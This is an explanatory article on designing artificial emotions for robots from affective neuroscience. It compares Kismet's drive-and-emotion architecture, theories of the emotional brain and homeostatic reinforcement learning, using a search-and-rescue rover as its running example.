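# Using the Neuroscience of Emotion to Design Artificial Emotions for Robots

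## What emotion does in a brain and what it could do in a robot

An artificial emotion is a mechanism in a machine that plays some of the roles emotion plays in animals, whether or not the machine feels anything. A robot with artificial fear might drop its current task when something threatens it, turn its sensors towards the threat and record where it appeared. Engineers who build these mechanisms often take their ideas from affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion. Robots are bad at ranking competing needs and at changing their whole behaviour within moments when circumstances change, but animals do both well.

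*Who Needs Emotions?* (Fellous and Arbib, 2005) covers emotion first in brains and then in robots, with chapters by neuroscientists including Joseph LeDoux and Edmund Rolls and roboticists including Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks. Arbib's closing chapter is titled "Beware the Passionate Robot". *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines artificial emotion as integrating emotion states into an AI system's internal representations and decisions, without implying human-like feeling. Artificial neural networks likewise took inspiration from the brain without replicating it.

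### Emotion, feeling, mood and drive

Researchers have never agreed on what an emotion is. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* cites a review that collected 92 definitions, along with nine statements from sceptics. A designer can still use a working, functional definition, in which an emotion is a temporary internal state that is triggered by something that matters to the system and changes attention, learning and action together. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion. In *Emotions*, a review of what brain research offers robotics, Arbib and Fellous (2004) leave feelings aside because nobody has a criterion for saying that a robot has them.

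Moods differ from emotions mainly in their time course. *Do we feel colours?* describes emotions as rapid, brief and intense responses to relevant changes, and moods as diffuse states that last longer. A drive, by contrast, measures how far internal variables, such as energy or temperature, are from their set points, and motivates action to bring them back. Hunger, the usual example, builds up even without a trigger, whereas fear needs one.

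The borders are blurry in practice. The roboticist Ronald Arkin notes that most ethologists, who study animal behaviour in natural settings, say "motivation" where others say "emotion". He prefers to ask what capabilities emotions, however defined, could give a robot that an unemotional robot cannot have. That test is hard to meet, since a programmer can usually produce any single behaviour another way. It may be fairer to ask whether the emotion-like mechanism produces the behaviour more reliably or with fewer resources.

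### Showing an emotion and being organised by one

Arbib and Fellous distinguish emotional expression from emotion's role in organising an individual's own behaviour. Expression serves communication and social coordination. A scream, for example, conveys almost nothing about the cause of the alarm but has a large effect on those who hear it. Emotion also influences what an individual attends to, what it learns and which action it selects. The two evolved together in animals, but a robot can have either one alone. A tutoring program can display a scripted smile with no internal state behind it, and a machine with no face can have a state that makes it stop, back away and avoid the spot in future.

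Expression has drawbacks as well as uses. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Adriana Hamacher and colleagues in which people did an assembly task with a robot. Users found an expressive, apologetic version more personable than a neutral one, but the expressive version took significantly longer to finish the job.

Kismet, a robot head that Breazeal developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 2000, shows how easily emotional expression gets confused with the internal drives behind it. Of its 21 movable joints, 15 work its eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. Most people know it for its face, and Arbib and Fellous themselves cite it as a case of emotional expression. Time's *The Machine Nurturer* reported that its drives appeared only as bar graphs on an attached computer.

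*Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes Kismet's three drives: a social drive to engage with people, a stimulation drive to engage with toys, and a fatigue drive to rest. Each has a middle range in which the robot is in balance. If nobody comes near, the social drive moves into an under-stimulated range, and Kismet becomes more likely to look for a face. If somebody gets too close to its eyes, the drive moves into an overwhelmed range, and Kismet becomes more likely to turn away. The active drive also determines what counts as desirable, so a colourful toy is desirable when the stimulation drive is active but undesirable when the social drive is.

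The emotions work faster, on top of the drives. Software detectors pick out significant events, and each event carries three numbers between −1250 and +1250:

- arousal, for how stimulating the event is
- valence, for how favourable it is
- stance, for whether the robot should approach or withdraw

Breazeal set the numbers by hand. A toy that moves too fast and too close gets an arousal of 1200, a valence of −1000 and a stance of −1000. Nine emotion processes, among them fear, joy and boredom, then compete, and the one with the highest activation wins. Breazeal computes the activation as

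A = E + B + P − δ

where E is how well current events match the emotion, B is a fixed offset that makes the emotion easier or harder to trigger, P is a bonus for the emotion already active, and δ is a decay term. The bonus stops Kismet from flickering between states, and the decay returns an emotion to its baseline within seconds. The drives change more slowly and give the robot something like a mood.

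When the fear process wins, the same three numbers set Kismet's facial expression, and the process also activates an escape behaviour in which Kismet closes its eyes and turns its head away. Breazeal gave the expression a lower threshold than the escape, so that a person sees a frightened face first and has time to back off. One mechanism produces both the display and the change in behaviour, but an onlooker who sees only the display can think that is all the mechanism does.

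Breazeal used a questionnaire to test whether people could read Kismet's facial expressions. Seventeen people, twelve of them children, matched photographs of the face to one of ten labels. Their accuracy ranged from 47% for fear to 83% for sorrow, where guessing would give 10%, so they could read the face fairly well. The questionnaire did not test whether the drives improved Kismet's behaviour.

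### A loud crash, traced through a brain

The organising role is easier to see in an animal. Suppose a rat is feeding when a shelf crashes to the floor behind it.

The startle reflex comes first. *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment* reports that in the rat, cells at the first relay in the brainstem (the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord) respond in about 2.2 milliseconds. Giant neurons at the next stage respond at 5.2 milliseconds, and the muscles at 6 to 10. *Modulation of physiological reflexes by pain* describes a path with only four synapses (junctions between neurons), which is too short to work out what fell.

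Meanwhile, information about the sound travels up to the thalamus, a relay station for the senses in the middle of the brain. From there it can reach the amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe that is central to learning which stimuli signal threat or reward. *Auditory fear conditioning alters neural gain in the cochlear nucleus* describes two parallel pathways to the amygdala, one direct and one through the auditory cortex, which analyses the sound in more detail.

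Animal studies established the direct pathway long ago, but the evidence that humans use one is new, and I would not call the matter settled. Cinca-Tomás, Kosteletou-Kassotaki and colleagues (2026), in *An auditory “low road” for threat processing in humans*, taught volunteers that one voice predicted an unpleasant burst of noise and another did not. Once the training had begun, voices whose loudness fluctuated rapidly, as in a scream, produced a stronger brain response within 30 to 78 milliseconds. In a second group, people with denser fibres between the auditory thalamus and the right amygdala had stronger amygdala responses to rapidly fluctuating threat voices.

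In a closer analysis, the early brain response was no larger for the voice that predicted the noise than for the safe voice. A correlation with fibre density also cannot show that the signal travelled along those fibres.

The amygdala responds more strongly to the crash if a similar one once came just before pain, and it signals several regions at once. One of them is the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that monitors variables such as energy and temperature and controls hormone release. Arbib and Fellous follow the anatomist Larry Swanson, who described a "behavioural control column" of linked hypothalamic nuclei, with different groups for exploration, eating, defence and reproduction. After the crash, defence takes over from eating. The rat freezes or runs, its heart rate changes and stress hormones enter its blood.

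The alarm also reaches the neuromodulatory nuclei, small clusters of cells, mostly in the brainstem and midbrain, that release chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline across much of the brain. Each chemical carries little information, but because neurons have different mixtures of receptors, it changes different circuits in different ways. These changes last from a few milliseconds to hours. Arbib and Fellous compare this to the scream because it is also a simple message with a large effect, though it is sent between brain areas instead of between animals.

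The insula, a fold of cortex on the side of the brain, now receives signals about the rat's racing heart and tense gut. This sensing of the body's state is called interoception. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keeps track of the wider situation. Two overlapping regions within it, the orbitofrontal and ventromedial cortex, track expected outcomes and revise those expectations when outcomes change. If nothing follows the crash, signals from the prefrontal cortex to the amygdala help calm the response, and the rat returns to its food. Monkeys with damage to the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex tend to respond inappropriately.

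No single region in this chain is the seat of emotion, and theorists dispute what each one contributes. But good experimental evidence supports separating the reflex from the longer state that follows it. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) directed puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. Both species blinked at once and then kept their eyes partly closed for longer than the puff lasted. Ketamine, a drug that blunts emotion, reduced the prolonged closure but not the blink. On ketamine, the human volunteers still noticed the puffs but largely stopped describing them as unpleasant.

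Electrodes in the brain recorded a matching pattern, in which a signal spread quickly almost everywhere and was followed by persistent activity that the drug blocked. After a series of puffs, mice also made less effort to obtain rewards, so the state affected behaviour unrelated to their eyes. The human recordings come from only seven patients, and a puff of air is a mild annoyance, so applying the result to terror or grief takes some extrapolation. Still, it gives a designer two definite properties to copy, because an emotion, unlike a reflex, outlasts its trigger and affects other activities.

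### What a robot can borrow

Biologists sum up an animal's priorities as feeding, fighting, fleeing and reproduction, but a robot's are different. Arbib and Fellous observe that robots are built in factories rather than reproducing, and that designers normally assume a reliable power supply, so the tasks a robot has to perform largely define its ecological niche. A faithful copy of the rat's hypothalamus would therefore include mechanisms for mating, which a robot does not need, and lack the ones its tasks require.

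The chemistry doesn't transfer to a robot either. Dopamine affects a neuron because the neuron has receptors for it, and a processor has none. But an engineer can borrow the function of a compact signal that reaches many processes at once and alters each differently. Arbib and Fellous suggest that large-scale broadcast signals in a robot's software could do this.

A rover searching a collapsed building for survivors runs on a battery and has no reliable power supply under the rubble, so it needs something close to hunger. Its motor can overheat, so it also needs something like fatigue. It doesn't need a mating drive or a smile, but it does need a strong tendency, which rats don't have, to keep looking for people.

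Kismet's arithmetic also works on a rover without a face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a low battery contributes an arousal of −1000, a valence of −200 and a stance of 0, because the rover should slow down and save energy. Masonry then starts to fall, and it contributes the values Breazeal gave a threatening toy, which are 1200, −1000 and −1000. The averages are 100, −600 and −500. Arousal is now almost neutral, so the rover keeps driving under the falling masonry. Breazeal met this problem in an early version of Kismet, where tiredness cancelled out the alarm. She solved it by giving each emotion its own filter. If the fear process accepts only arousal above 500 and valence and stance below −500, it excludes the battery's values and receives only the masonry's, so the rover retreats even when its battery is low.

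A simulation gives some evidence that a state of this kind is useful. *The other half of the embodied mind* (2011) describes simulated wheeled robots that had to find food and avoid a predator. An evolutionary procedure tuned the neural networks that controlled them. Some networks had an additional "emotional circuit", whose units responded to the predator and could stay active after the triggering signal ended. Robots with the circuit stopped eating sooner when the predator appeared, and they lived longer. But the circuit added neurons as well as persistence, so this comparison alone does not show which of the two helped. The article also describes such emotions as really "felt" because they play a role in behaviour, but this is a much weaker meaning of "felt" than conscious experience.

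Most learning robots rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step the program registers its situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It keeps an estimate of the reward each action will lead to, and after each attempt it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error. If the rover's estimate for entering a stairwell is 4 points, it receives 10, and the fraction is 0.1, the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 4.6. To account for later rewards, the program also adds the estimated value of the situation it has just reached, usually slightly discounted, to the reward it received. Over many runs, a doorway gains value because survivors tend to lie beyond it. The program must sometimes try actions with lower estimates, because some may turn out to be better. An artificial emotion can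 be part of the reward, for instance as a penalty when the battery runs low, or it can change how fast the program learns and how much it explores.

Li and colleagues used their own scale to rate the maturity of artificial emotion's functions. They rate the generation of text or speech in a requested emotional style as mature. They rate internal signals grounded in a robot's own stakes as "early", based on experiments in which iCub, a humanoid robot, moved more cautiously as its battery ran down. They list drives based on internal needs as absent. That seems too harsh, given Kismet's three drives and the simulated robots in *The other half of the embodied mind*, some of which had hunger and thirst sensors. But the general picture, in which expression is far more mature than organisation, looks right.

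### Deriving emotions from rules

Appraisal theory, from psychology, offers another way to give a machine emotions, one that needs no brain anatomy. It holds that an emotion results from evaluating an event against one's goals. A programmer can write this as rules in which a bad event leads to fear if it is likely, distress if it has already happened, and anger if somebody is to blame for it. Arbib and Fellous consider such rules good candidates for simulating the appearance of human emotional behaviour, though without the "heat" that biology supplies. They object that many robots will never deal with a person, and so need a more abstract account of emotion than a list of human emotions.

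Appraisal can do more than this suggests. Li and colleagues describe EMA, a model by Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch that continually re-evaluates progress towards goals, outside threats and the gap between expectation and outcome. The results determine whether the program keeps, adjusts or abandons a goal, so appraisal organises its behaviour. Kismet is also a mixture, since it appraises events and has drives.

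A designer who uses appraisal rules starts from emotions that people can name and works out when each one should occur. For the rover, the designer might define a 60% chance of losing the motor as fear, but would still have to decide how fear affects the rover's speed, route, sensors and learning. A designer who starts from the brain considers those effects from the outset, and may end up with a useful state that people have no name for.

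## Choosing a theory of the emotional brain to build from

Neuroscientists disagree about what an emotion consists of, so anyone copying the emotional brain first has to choose a theory, and that choice affects almost all of the design. If animals inherit a separate circuit for each emotion, the rover needs a fear program, a hunger program and so on, and its builder can write and test each one alone. If rewards and punishments produce emotions, the rover mainly needs a good learning algorithm and a sensible set of rewards. If the brain constructs emotions from bodily sensations and learned concepts, the rover needs sensors for its own condition and a lot of experience. If emotion is inseparable from perception and thought, the builder has to include it in every part of the controller.

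### Inherited circuits

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who worked mainly with rats, argued that mammals inherit seven emotional systems, rooted in evolutionarily old regions beneath the cortex. His best evidence came from electrical stimulation of the brain. A small current at the right site makes an animal attack, flee or search its surroundings, and similar sites produce similar behaviour in different mammals. Animals will also work to switch the current on at some sites and off at others, so the stimulation seems to matter to them and not just trigger movements.

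LeDoux, who studied how the amygdala processes threats, started from a similar position. *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* (Cañamero, 2019) lists three principles from LeDoux's earlier work: emotions involve primitive circuits conserved across evolution, cognitive circuits can sometimes function independently of emotion, and a stimulus takes both a fast and a slow route. LeDoux also advised computer modellers to take one emotion at a time. He later used the term "survival circuits" for the primitive circuits that handle needs such as defence, feeding and temperature, and reserved the word "fear" for the conscious experience. The later vocabulary suits robot builders because they can judge a survival circuit by whether it protects the machine, without deciding whether the machine is afraid.

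People with amygdala damage provide the best human evidence for a specialised threat circuit. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* collects studies in which their startle reflex did not increase normally when something threatening was present, and they sweated less than normal before an unpleasant event. They also had trouble recognising fear in other people's faces and learning that a signal predicted something unpleasant. These tests have little in common except threat, so a single damaged threat circuit is a natural explanation.

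A robot built on this theory has a separate mechanism for each emotion, as Cañamero's early simulated agents did. They lived in a two-dimensional world called Gridland, which contained food-like resources, obstacles, friendly agents and hostile ones that could kill them. Each agent had a simulated body, with variables to keep within limits, and a set of basic emotions, each with its own triggers, effects and purpose. The emotions normally helped an agent stay alive, but they could do harm when they were too strong or occurred in the wrong situation. Excessive anger could make an agent bump into things and injure itself, or disturb the neural network that recognised objects, so that the agent interacted with the wrong object.

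The main objection is that the builder has to decide in advance which emotions exist and what each is for. Cañamero acknowledges that a design like Gridland cannot show how an emotion might emerge from other processes, or how little machinery could produce emotion-like behaviour. She also asks what properties software needs to be called an "amygdala", and how misleading that label might be. If the real amygdala isn't a fear module, the label could be very misleading.

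### Patients who panicked without an amygdala

Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, sometimes destroys the amygdala on both sides of the brain. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* cites studies of a patient with this damage who could not acquire conditioned responses to unpleasant stimuli or recognise fearful ones. If the amygdala produced all fear, nothing should frighten such a patient.

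Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested this in 2013 by asking three patients with damage to both amygdalas to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly produces a feeling of suffocation. All three had panic attacks, compared with three of twelve people with intact brains. If each patient had a one-in-four chance of panicking, as in the comparison group, all three would panic only about one time in 64. That figure overstates the evidence a little because two of the patients were identical twins, so they weren't independent cases. Healthy people's reactions also vary a lot. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* cites an experiment in which only half the participants reported more fear and anxiety after two inhalations of air with between 9% and 35% carbon dioxide.

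The result is even more surprising because the amygdala has its own neurons that sense carbon dioxide. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* estimates that these neurons are about ten times less sensitive than the main sensor in the brainstem, yet stimulating them with the gas still produces responses associated with fear and panic. One would expect a person without them to panic less. *Subregional Shape Alterations* raises the possibility that an intact amygdala helps inhibit panic attacks. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* points to a wider network for the carbon dioxide response, which includes the amygdala, the hypothalamus and two of the brainstem's neuromodulatory nuclei.

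A single case of panic without an amygdala is enough to show that fear doesn't require one, though three patients are too few to establish how panic works. The finding doesn't rule out specialised circuits. The amygdala seems to matter most for threats in the outside world, many of which an animal has to learn about, whereas suffocation is detected inside the body and can trigger alarm by other routes. A rover should have the same redundancy, so that if its software for recognising falling masonry fails, the temperature sensor in the motor can still stop the rover.

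### States produced by reward and punishment

Rolls defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishments. A reward is anything an animal will work to obtain, and a punishment is anything it will work to escape or avoid. A signal that predicts punishment produces fear, the loss of an expected reward produces frustration or sadness, and the end of a punishment produces relief. Rolls argues that genes can specify goals without specifying how to reach them. An animal that inherits a liking for sugar can learn to climb, dig or steal for it, so these actions don't each have to evolve.

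The strongest evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex. Neurons there respond to the taste or sight of a food when a monkey is hungry and stop responding once it has eaten enough of that food, so their activity reflects the food's current value. People with damage to the region often keep choosing an option after it no longer brings a reward.

Fellous (2004), in *From Human Emotions to Robot Emotions*, lists ten functions that Rolls attributes to emotion. Emotions prepare the body, make responses flexible, trigger motivated behaviour and keep it going. They aid communication and social bonding, improve survival, influence thought, and help store and recall memories. Fellous considers it an open question how many of these functions require emotions, and how many a robot needs.

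This theory is the easiest of the four to build, because reinforcement learning already works with reward and punishment. The designer rewards the robot for meeting its needs and lets it learn the rest. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) surveys the field. Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam were already working on emotion-triggered learning for robots in 1998.

However, a designer has to choose the rewards and put them all on one scale. Suppose the rover gets 10 points for hearing a survivor and loses 10 for damaging its camera. A minute in which both happen scores zero, the same as a minute in which nothing happens, though the rover should behave very differently after each. Rolls's theory partly avoids this problem because it distinguishes emotions by the reward or punishment involved, but a program that keeps only the total loses that distinction.

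A signal of value may be useful even if it doesn't follow reward. Cañamero's group gave a small humanoid robot two needs, for "food" and "water", and a simulated pleasure signal that made it more inclined to interact with what it saw. In some environments, the robot kept its internal variables in the best condition when pleasure stayed at a constant, moderate level unrelated to meeting its needs.

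### Emotions constructed from sensation and concepts

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain makes an emotion by applying a learned concept to core affect, a general sense of how pleasant and how activated one feels. The brain may interpret a pounding heart as anxiety before an exam and as excitement before a concert. Two instances of anger may therefore have little in common physically, even in the same person. Barrett rejects the assumption that fear, anger and sadness are natural units with their own mechanisms.

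Her strongest evidence comes from brain imaging. *Towards a constructionist approach to emotions* sets out two tests that any "one region per emotion" theory must pass. The region for fear should become more active every time someone is afraid (consistency), and fear should have a neural pattern that no other emotion shares (specificity).

*Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes how a group led by Barrett and Tor Wager looked for brain regions specific to individual emotions by pooling the results of many studies. *The embodied brain* reports that these studies dated from 1990 to 2007. One analysis looked for areas that tended to be active together and found six functional groups, which included circuitry for language, vision and planning. Another compared the activity for each emotion in 10 mm areas with the average for the other four emotions. For example, activity for fear had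 to exceed the average for anger, happiness, sadness and disgust. Every area that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other.

This is strong evidence against whole brain regions being specific to single emotions, but it doesn't show that all emotions look alike in the brain. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* pooled 148 studies and used the overall pattern of activity to identify which of five emotions each study had examined. The model was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The patterns were spread over many systems that also serve attention, memory and perception. The amygdala and the insula were involved in fear and disgust but were neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

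*The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* tested the theories more directly, comparing brain scans of people experiencing different emotions with eight predictions, written in advance, on which the basic-emotion and constructionist theories disagreed. The results favoured construction. Much of the brain activity was particular to the individual, and the rest was largely common to all the emotions. This fits poorly with the Bayesian model, which found patterns that distinguish one emotion from another across studies, though neither result supports a separate region for each emotion.

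Defenders of inherited circuits reasonably reply that imaging is too coarse to test their theory. An area of 10 mm can include several of the amygdala's nuclei, so two separate but adjacent circuits would look like one shared region. Most volunteers in scanners are also looking at pictures or remembering events, which is very different from fleeing danger. Other meta-analyses have supported distinct basic emotions, and *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* still presents the two positions as the predominant schools of thought.

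An emotion can be a recognisable configuration of a robot's whole controller without being a component of it. The rover's fear might consist of a low speed, a wide camera sweep, fast learning and short-range planning, all at once. An engineer could identify this pattern from the rover's logs, even though its software has no separate fear module.

A robot that followed Barrett fully would also have to learn its emotional categories from experience. *Deep Emotion* (2018) describes one of the closer attempts, a three-layer model made of deep neural networks. The first layer quickly evaluates the outside world and the robot's internal body. The second holds an emotional memory, which adjusts those inborn evaluations to the robot's surroundings. The model still mixes theories, because its first layer is an appraisal module.

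The main objection to the constructionist theory is that animals defend themselves without any obvious need for concepts. Barrett can answer that freezing and fleeing are behaviours and not yet emotions. That may be right, but it makes her theory less useful to someone who first needs to get the rover to flee. Learned categories also need a lot of data, and a designer can't easily predict how a rover that relies on them will behave in a building unlike any in the training set.

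### Emotion integrated with cognition

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa goes further and argues that emotion and cognition are not separate systems. In an essay excerpted in MindBlog's *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017), he notes that roboticists have usually added emotion as a module that influences some of the other components. He finds this too limited, even if the module can bias everything in the way that attention boosts some inputs over others. He argues that emotional and motivational variables should influence every component and be influenced by every component in turn, and that the architecture should be "strongly non-modular".

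Pessoa's evidence is partly anatomical. Brain regions form densely interacting networks, and the imaging studies support him insofar as the areas active in emotion also do ordinary cognitive work. He also describes behavioural evidence, in a passage that Cañamero quotes, that things with emotional significance act as if they were more noticeable, which improves performance when they are relevant to the task and impairs it when they are not. A rover with this property would spot a cracked wall sooner after a near miss, but might keep looking at cracks when it should be listening for voices.

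Engineers have good reasons to prefer modules, however. They can test, repair or replace one part without disturbing the others. If the rover has eight components that all influence each other, there are 8 × 7 = 56 connections to check. If one of the eight is an emotion module that exchanges signals with the other seven, only 14 connections run to and from it. The integrated design also makes it harder to find out whether emotion helps, because it has no emotion module that an experimenter could remove. And although the brain is densely interconnected, we can't conclude from this that the interconnection is what makes animals behave well. Evolution modifies existing structures, and there may never have been an easy way for it to separate emotion from the brain's other functions.

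### Fellous's guidelines for robot emotions

Fellous shares Pessoa's view that the brain has no emotion centre. He argues that no surgeon could remove fear by destroying some set of brain areas without also damaging functions that have nothing to do with emotion. He treats emotions as changing patterns of neuromodulation that affect many areas together, and from this he derives four guidelines for robots:

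1. Do not implement emotions as a separate, specialised module that computes an emotional value on some dimension. Such a module is useful as a first step, but it cannot handle the range of emotions, their very different time scales or their interaction with what the robot has newly learned.
2. Do not treat emotions simply as the result of cognitive evaluations. Evaluations explain some emotions but almost certainly not all, so a set of if-then rules would be too limited.
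3. Do not compute emotions as combinations, linear or non-linear, of a fixed set of basic emotions. That would assume that the basic emotions are independent of one another.
4. Let emotions have their own course over time, and let them interact with one another. Treating them as "states" misses the way they emerge, grow and subside, which may itself be useful to the robot.

One of his examples for the last point is a Halloween prank, in which fear gives way to anger at the pranksters and then to shame at having been angry with children. Each emotion depends on the one before it. A working definition of emotion as a temporary state is still usable if the builder also specifies how the state rises, fades and leads to other states.

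Kismet follows these guidelines only moderately well. Its emotions fade at their own rates, in line with the fourth guideline, but only one can win at a time. Kismet also scores events on three fixed dimensions, which is close to what the first guideline rules out.

Fellous suggests instead that the robot's operating system control some parameters of every process running in parallel, and that each process be able to influence that control in its own way. For the rover, one system-wide signal might lower the speed limit in the motor program, widen the sweep in the camera program and shorten the planner's horizon. The motor program could raise the signal when the motors overheat. A builder can add this to a modular controller without making every part depend directly on every other. It therefore looks like a practical compromise between an add-on module and Pessoa's full integration.

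The guidelines have weaknesses. Three of the four are about what to avoid, and Fellous, who points out that he is not a roboticist, calls his own suggestion "admittedly vague". Cañamero reports that her group's robots, whose simulated hormones alter what they perceive, satisfy three of the guidelines (she leaves out the one about combining basic emotions). This shows that engineers can follow the guidelines, but showing that they should would require comparing two robots on the same task, one that follows the guidelines and one that breaks them.

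### Too little contact with neuroscience

*Modeling Emotion to Enable Intelligent Behavior in Robots* (Belkaïd and Pessoa, 2023) concludes that existing proposals for modelling emotion in machines are not connected closely enough to neuroscientific evidence. It reviews work in affective computing (programs that recognise or simulate emotion), social robotics and neurorobotics (which uses models of the nervous system to control robots). An earlier version, *Emotion in Future Intelligent Machines* (2020), also describes the models as "quite limited".

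Both versions offer principles for future research, based on the argument that robots need much stronger integration of emotion-related processes. In his 2017 essay, Pessoa argues that builders need to do more than connect components in both directions. They have to make the significance of a percept, a plan or an action part of the computation from the start, and emotion must not be an add-on for reporting the robot's internal state.

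In a modular design, the rover's vision program reports a crack in the ceiling with 60% confidence, and an emotion module then rates how alarming that is. In an integrated design, being hit by debris lowers the rover's threshold for reporting cracks, so it may detect one that the vision program would otherwise have discarded. In the modular design, the emotion module can't respond to that crack because the vision program never reports it.

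The charge seems fair for robots whose emotions exist mainly for display, and for many appraisal programs. It is less fair to neurorobotics, a field Belkaïd himself has worked in. *Autonomous cognitive robots need emotional modulations* (Belkaid, Cuperlier and Gaussier, 2019) introduced a neurorobotic model called eMODUL. Drawing more closely on neuroscience also carries a risk, because the science changes. Cañamero notes that LeDoux's two-route hypothesis influenced many robot models, and that neuroscientists now debate it against rivals, including one with many routes. If a hypothesis turns out to be wrong about brains, a robot built on it can still work well, but its builder can no longer cite the brain as a reason for the design.

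### Could a scheduler do the same job?

All four theories assume that a robot benefits from emotion. Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional*, a blog post about Pessoa's argument, disputes this. In *Robot cognition requires machines that both think and feel*, Pessoa imagines robots on Mars that have to find their way to a destination and come up with alternatives. According to the post, there is no reason why planning routes and choosing between priorities should require emotion. Pessoa also gives the example of a car that breaks down in the desert, where urgency leads the driver to look for a quick fix while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. The post replies that one can appreciate urgency calmly and rationally, and that panic might well get in the way of the repair.

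A scheduler, a program that decides what to do next, can compute urgency and respond sensibly without anything resembling an emotion. Suppose the rover has 24% of its battery left and uses 0.8 percentage points a minute, which gives it 30 minutes. The way out takes 13 minutes, so it has 17 to spare. It detects faint tapping that would take 10 minutes to investigate, and the scheduler allows it. Then the motor overheats and the rover has to drive at half speed. If the battery drains at the same rate, the way out now takes 26 minutes, leaving only 4 to spare, while investigating would take 20. The scheduler sends the rover out at once and reports the tapping to the rescue team.

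The case for emotion is stronger when many settings have to change together quickly. Suppose masonry comes loose and the rover has to set its speed, camera direction, microphone sensitivity, planning range and learning rate. With three options for each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If evaluating each one takes 10 milliseconds, the scheduler needs about 2.4 seconds, but masonry falls 3 metres in about 0.8 seconds. A rover that chooses between four ready-made patterns needs 40 milliseconds. One reader made a similar point in the comments under the post, arguing that most decisions are too complex to calculate in reasonable time and that people who cannot feel pain injure themselves even when they are careful.

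A scheduler that switches to one of those four patterns after a significant event, and holds it for a while, has an artificial emotion in the functional sense. This is so even if, as a sceptic can point out, a good engineer would store the patterns there. Fellous makes a related point about operating systems, which already mobilise resources and set priorities. He regards these features as engineering hacks so long as they have little to do with one another, but thinks that making them interact, so that each improves the others, would be the start of an emotional system.

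The sceptic is right, then, that urgency alone doesn't require emotion, and Pessoa's examples don't show otherwise. The ready-made patterns don't require a non-modular architecture either. In the post, the sceptic also concedes that pure reason cannot supply goals, but thinks a few simple built-in drives would be enough. Another reader objected that these drives must be hard for the agent to change, because an agent that could rewrite its own motives might switch them off.

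### Matching the theory to the design aim

A builder can combine theories. A sensible rover design would include a few fixed protective circuits for heat, battery level and falling objects, because engineers can check these before anyone relies on them. The rover would learn from rewards where survivors tend to be, and it would use a few system-wide signals to change its settings together. Constructed emotions would be worth adding only if the rover also had to interpret what trapped people were feeling. A builder can still use separate circuits for each emotion despite the evidence against one brain region per emotion, but has to justify them by their reliability rather than by claiming that the brain works that way.

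| Design aim | Theory that suits it | What to build | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond reliably to a few known dangers and needs | Inherited circuits (Panksepp, LeDoux) | A separate circuit for each danger or need, with its own trigger and response | Misses whatever the designer did not foresee |
| Learn what is valuable or harmful in unfamiliar places | Reward and punishment (Rolls) | Reinforcement learning with rewards for needs and tasks | Somebody must weigh unlike rewards against each other |
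| Interpret its own condition, or people's emotions, in context | Constructed emotion (Barrett) | Internal sensors and emotional categories learned from experience | Needs a lot of data and is hard to predict |
| Change perception, planning and action together | Integration with cognition (Pessoa) | Emotional and motivational variables in every component | Hard to test, repair or remove in parts |

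## Giving the robot needs to regulate

Reinforcement learning finds the actions that bring the most reward, but someone has to decide what counts as a reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) observes that standard models leave this to the designer. In animals, it depends partly on the state of the body, since food is good for a rat when it is hungry but of little use when it is full. A designer can do something similar for a robot by picking a few internal variables for it to keep within bounds and rewarding it for whatever brings them back within those bounds.

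### Choosing variables, set points and limits

*Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* (Valenzo, Ciria and colleagues, 2022) lists energy, intact sensors and motor temperature as states that a robot has to maintain. The "viability zone" is the set of states in which the robot can still operate properly. A variable is worth regulating if the robot can measure it, can change it by acting, and performs worse when it drifts. Battery charge and motor temperature both qualify, but the battery's age doesn't because the robot can't change it.

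Each variable needs a set point, which is the value the rover should prefer, and a limit, beyond which something breaks or stops. Suppose charge runs from 0 to 1, with a set point of 0.8 and a limit of 0.1. The set point is below full because lithium batteries wear faster when they stay fully charged. For the motor, let 0 stand for 20 °C and 1 for 100 °C, with a set point of 0.3 (44 °C) and a limit of 0.95 (96 °C).

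The designer has to rescale the temperature in some way like this, or a deviation of 40 degrees would far outweigh a deviation of half a battery. The choice of scale also sets priorities. This one makes being half a battery short exactly as bad as being 40 °C too hot, and a designer who disagrees should change one of the scales.

### Turning deviation into reward

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that unmet needs create a drive, and that animals learn to do whatever reduces it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a formula that a reinforcement-learning program can use. They define the drive as

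D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where each h is the current value of an internal variable, h* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that the designer chooses. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

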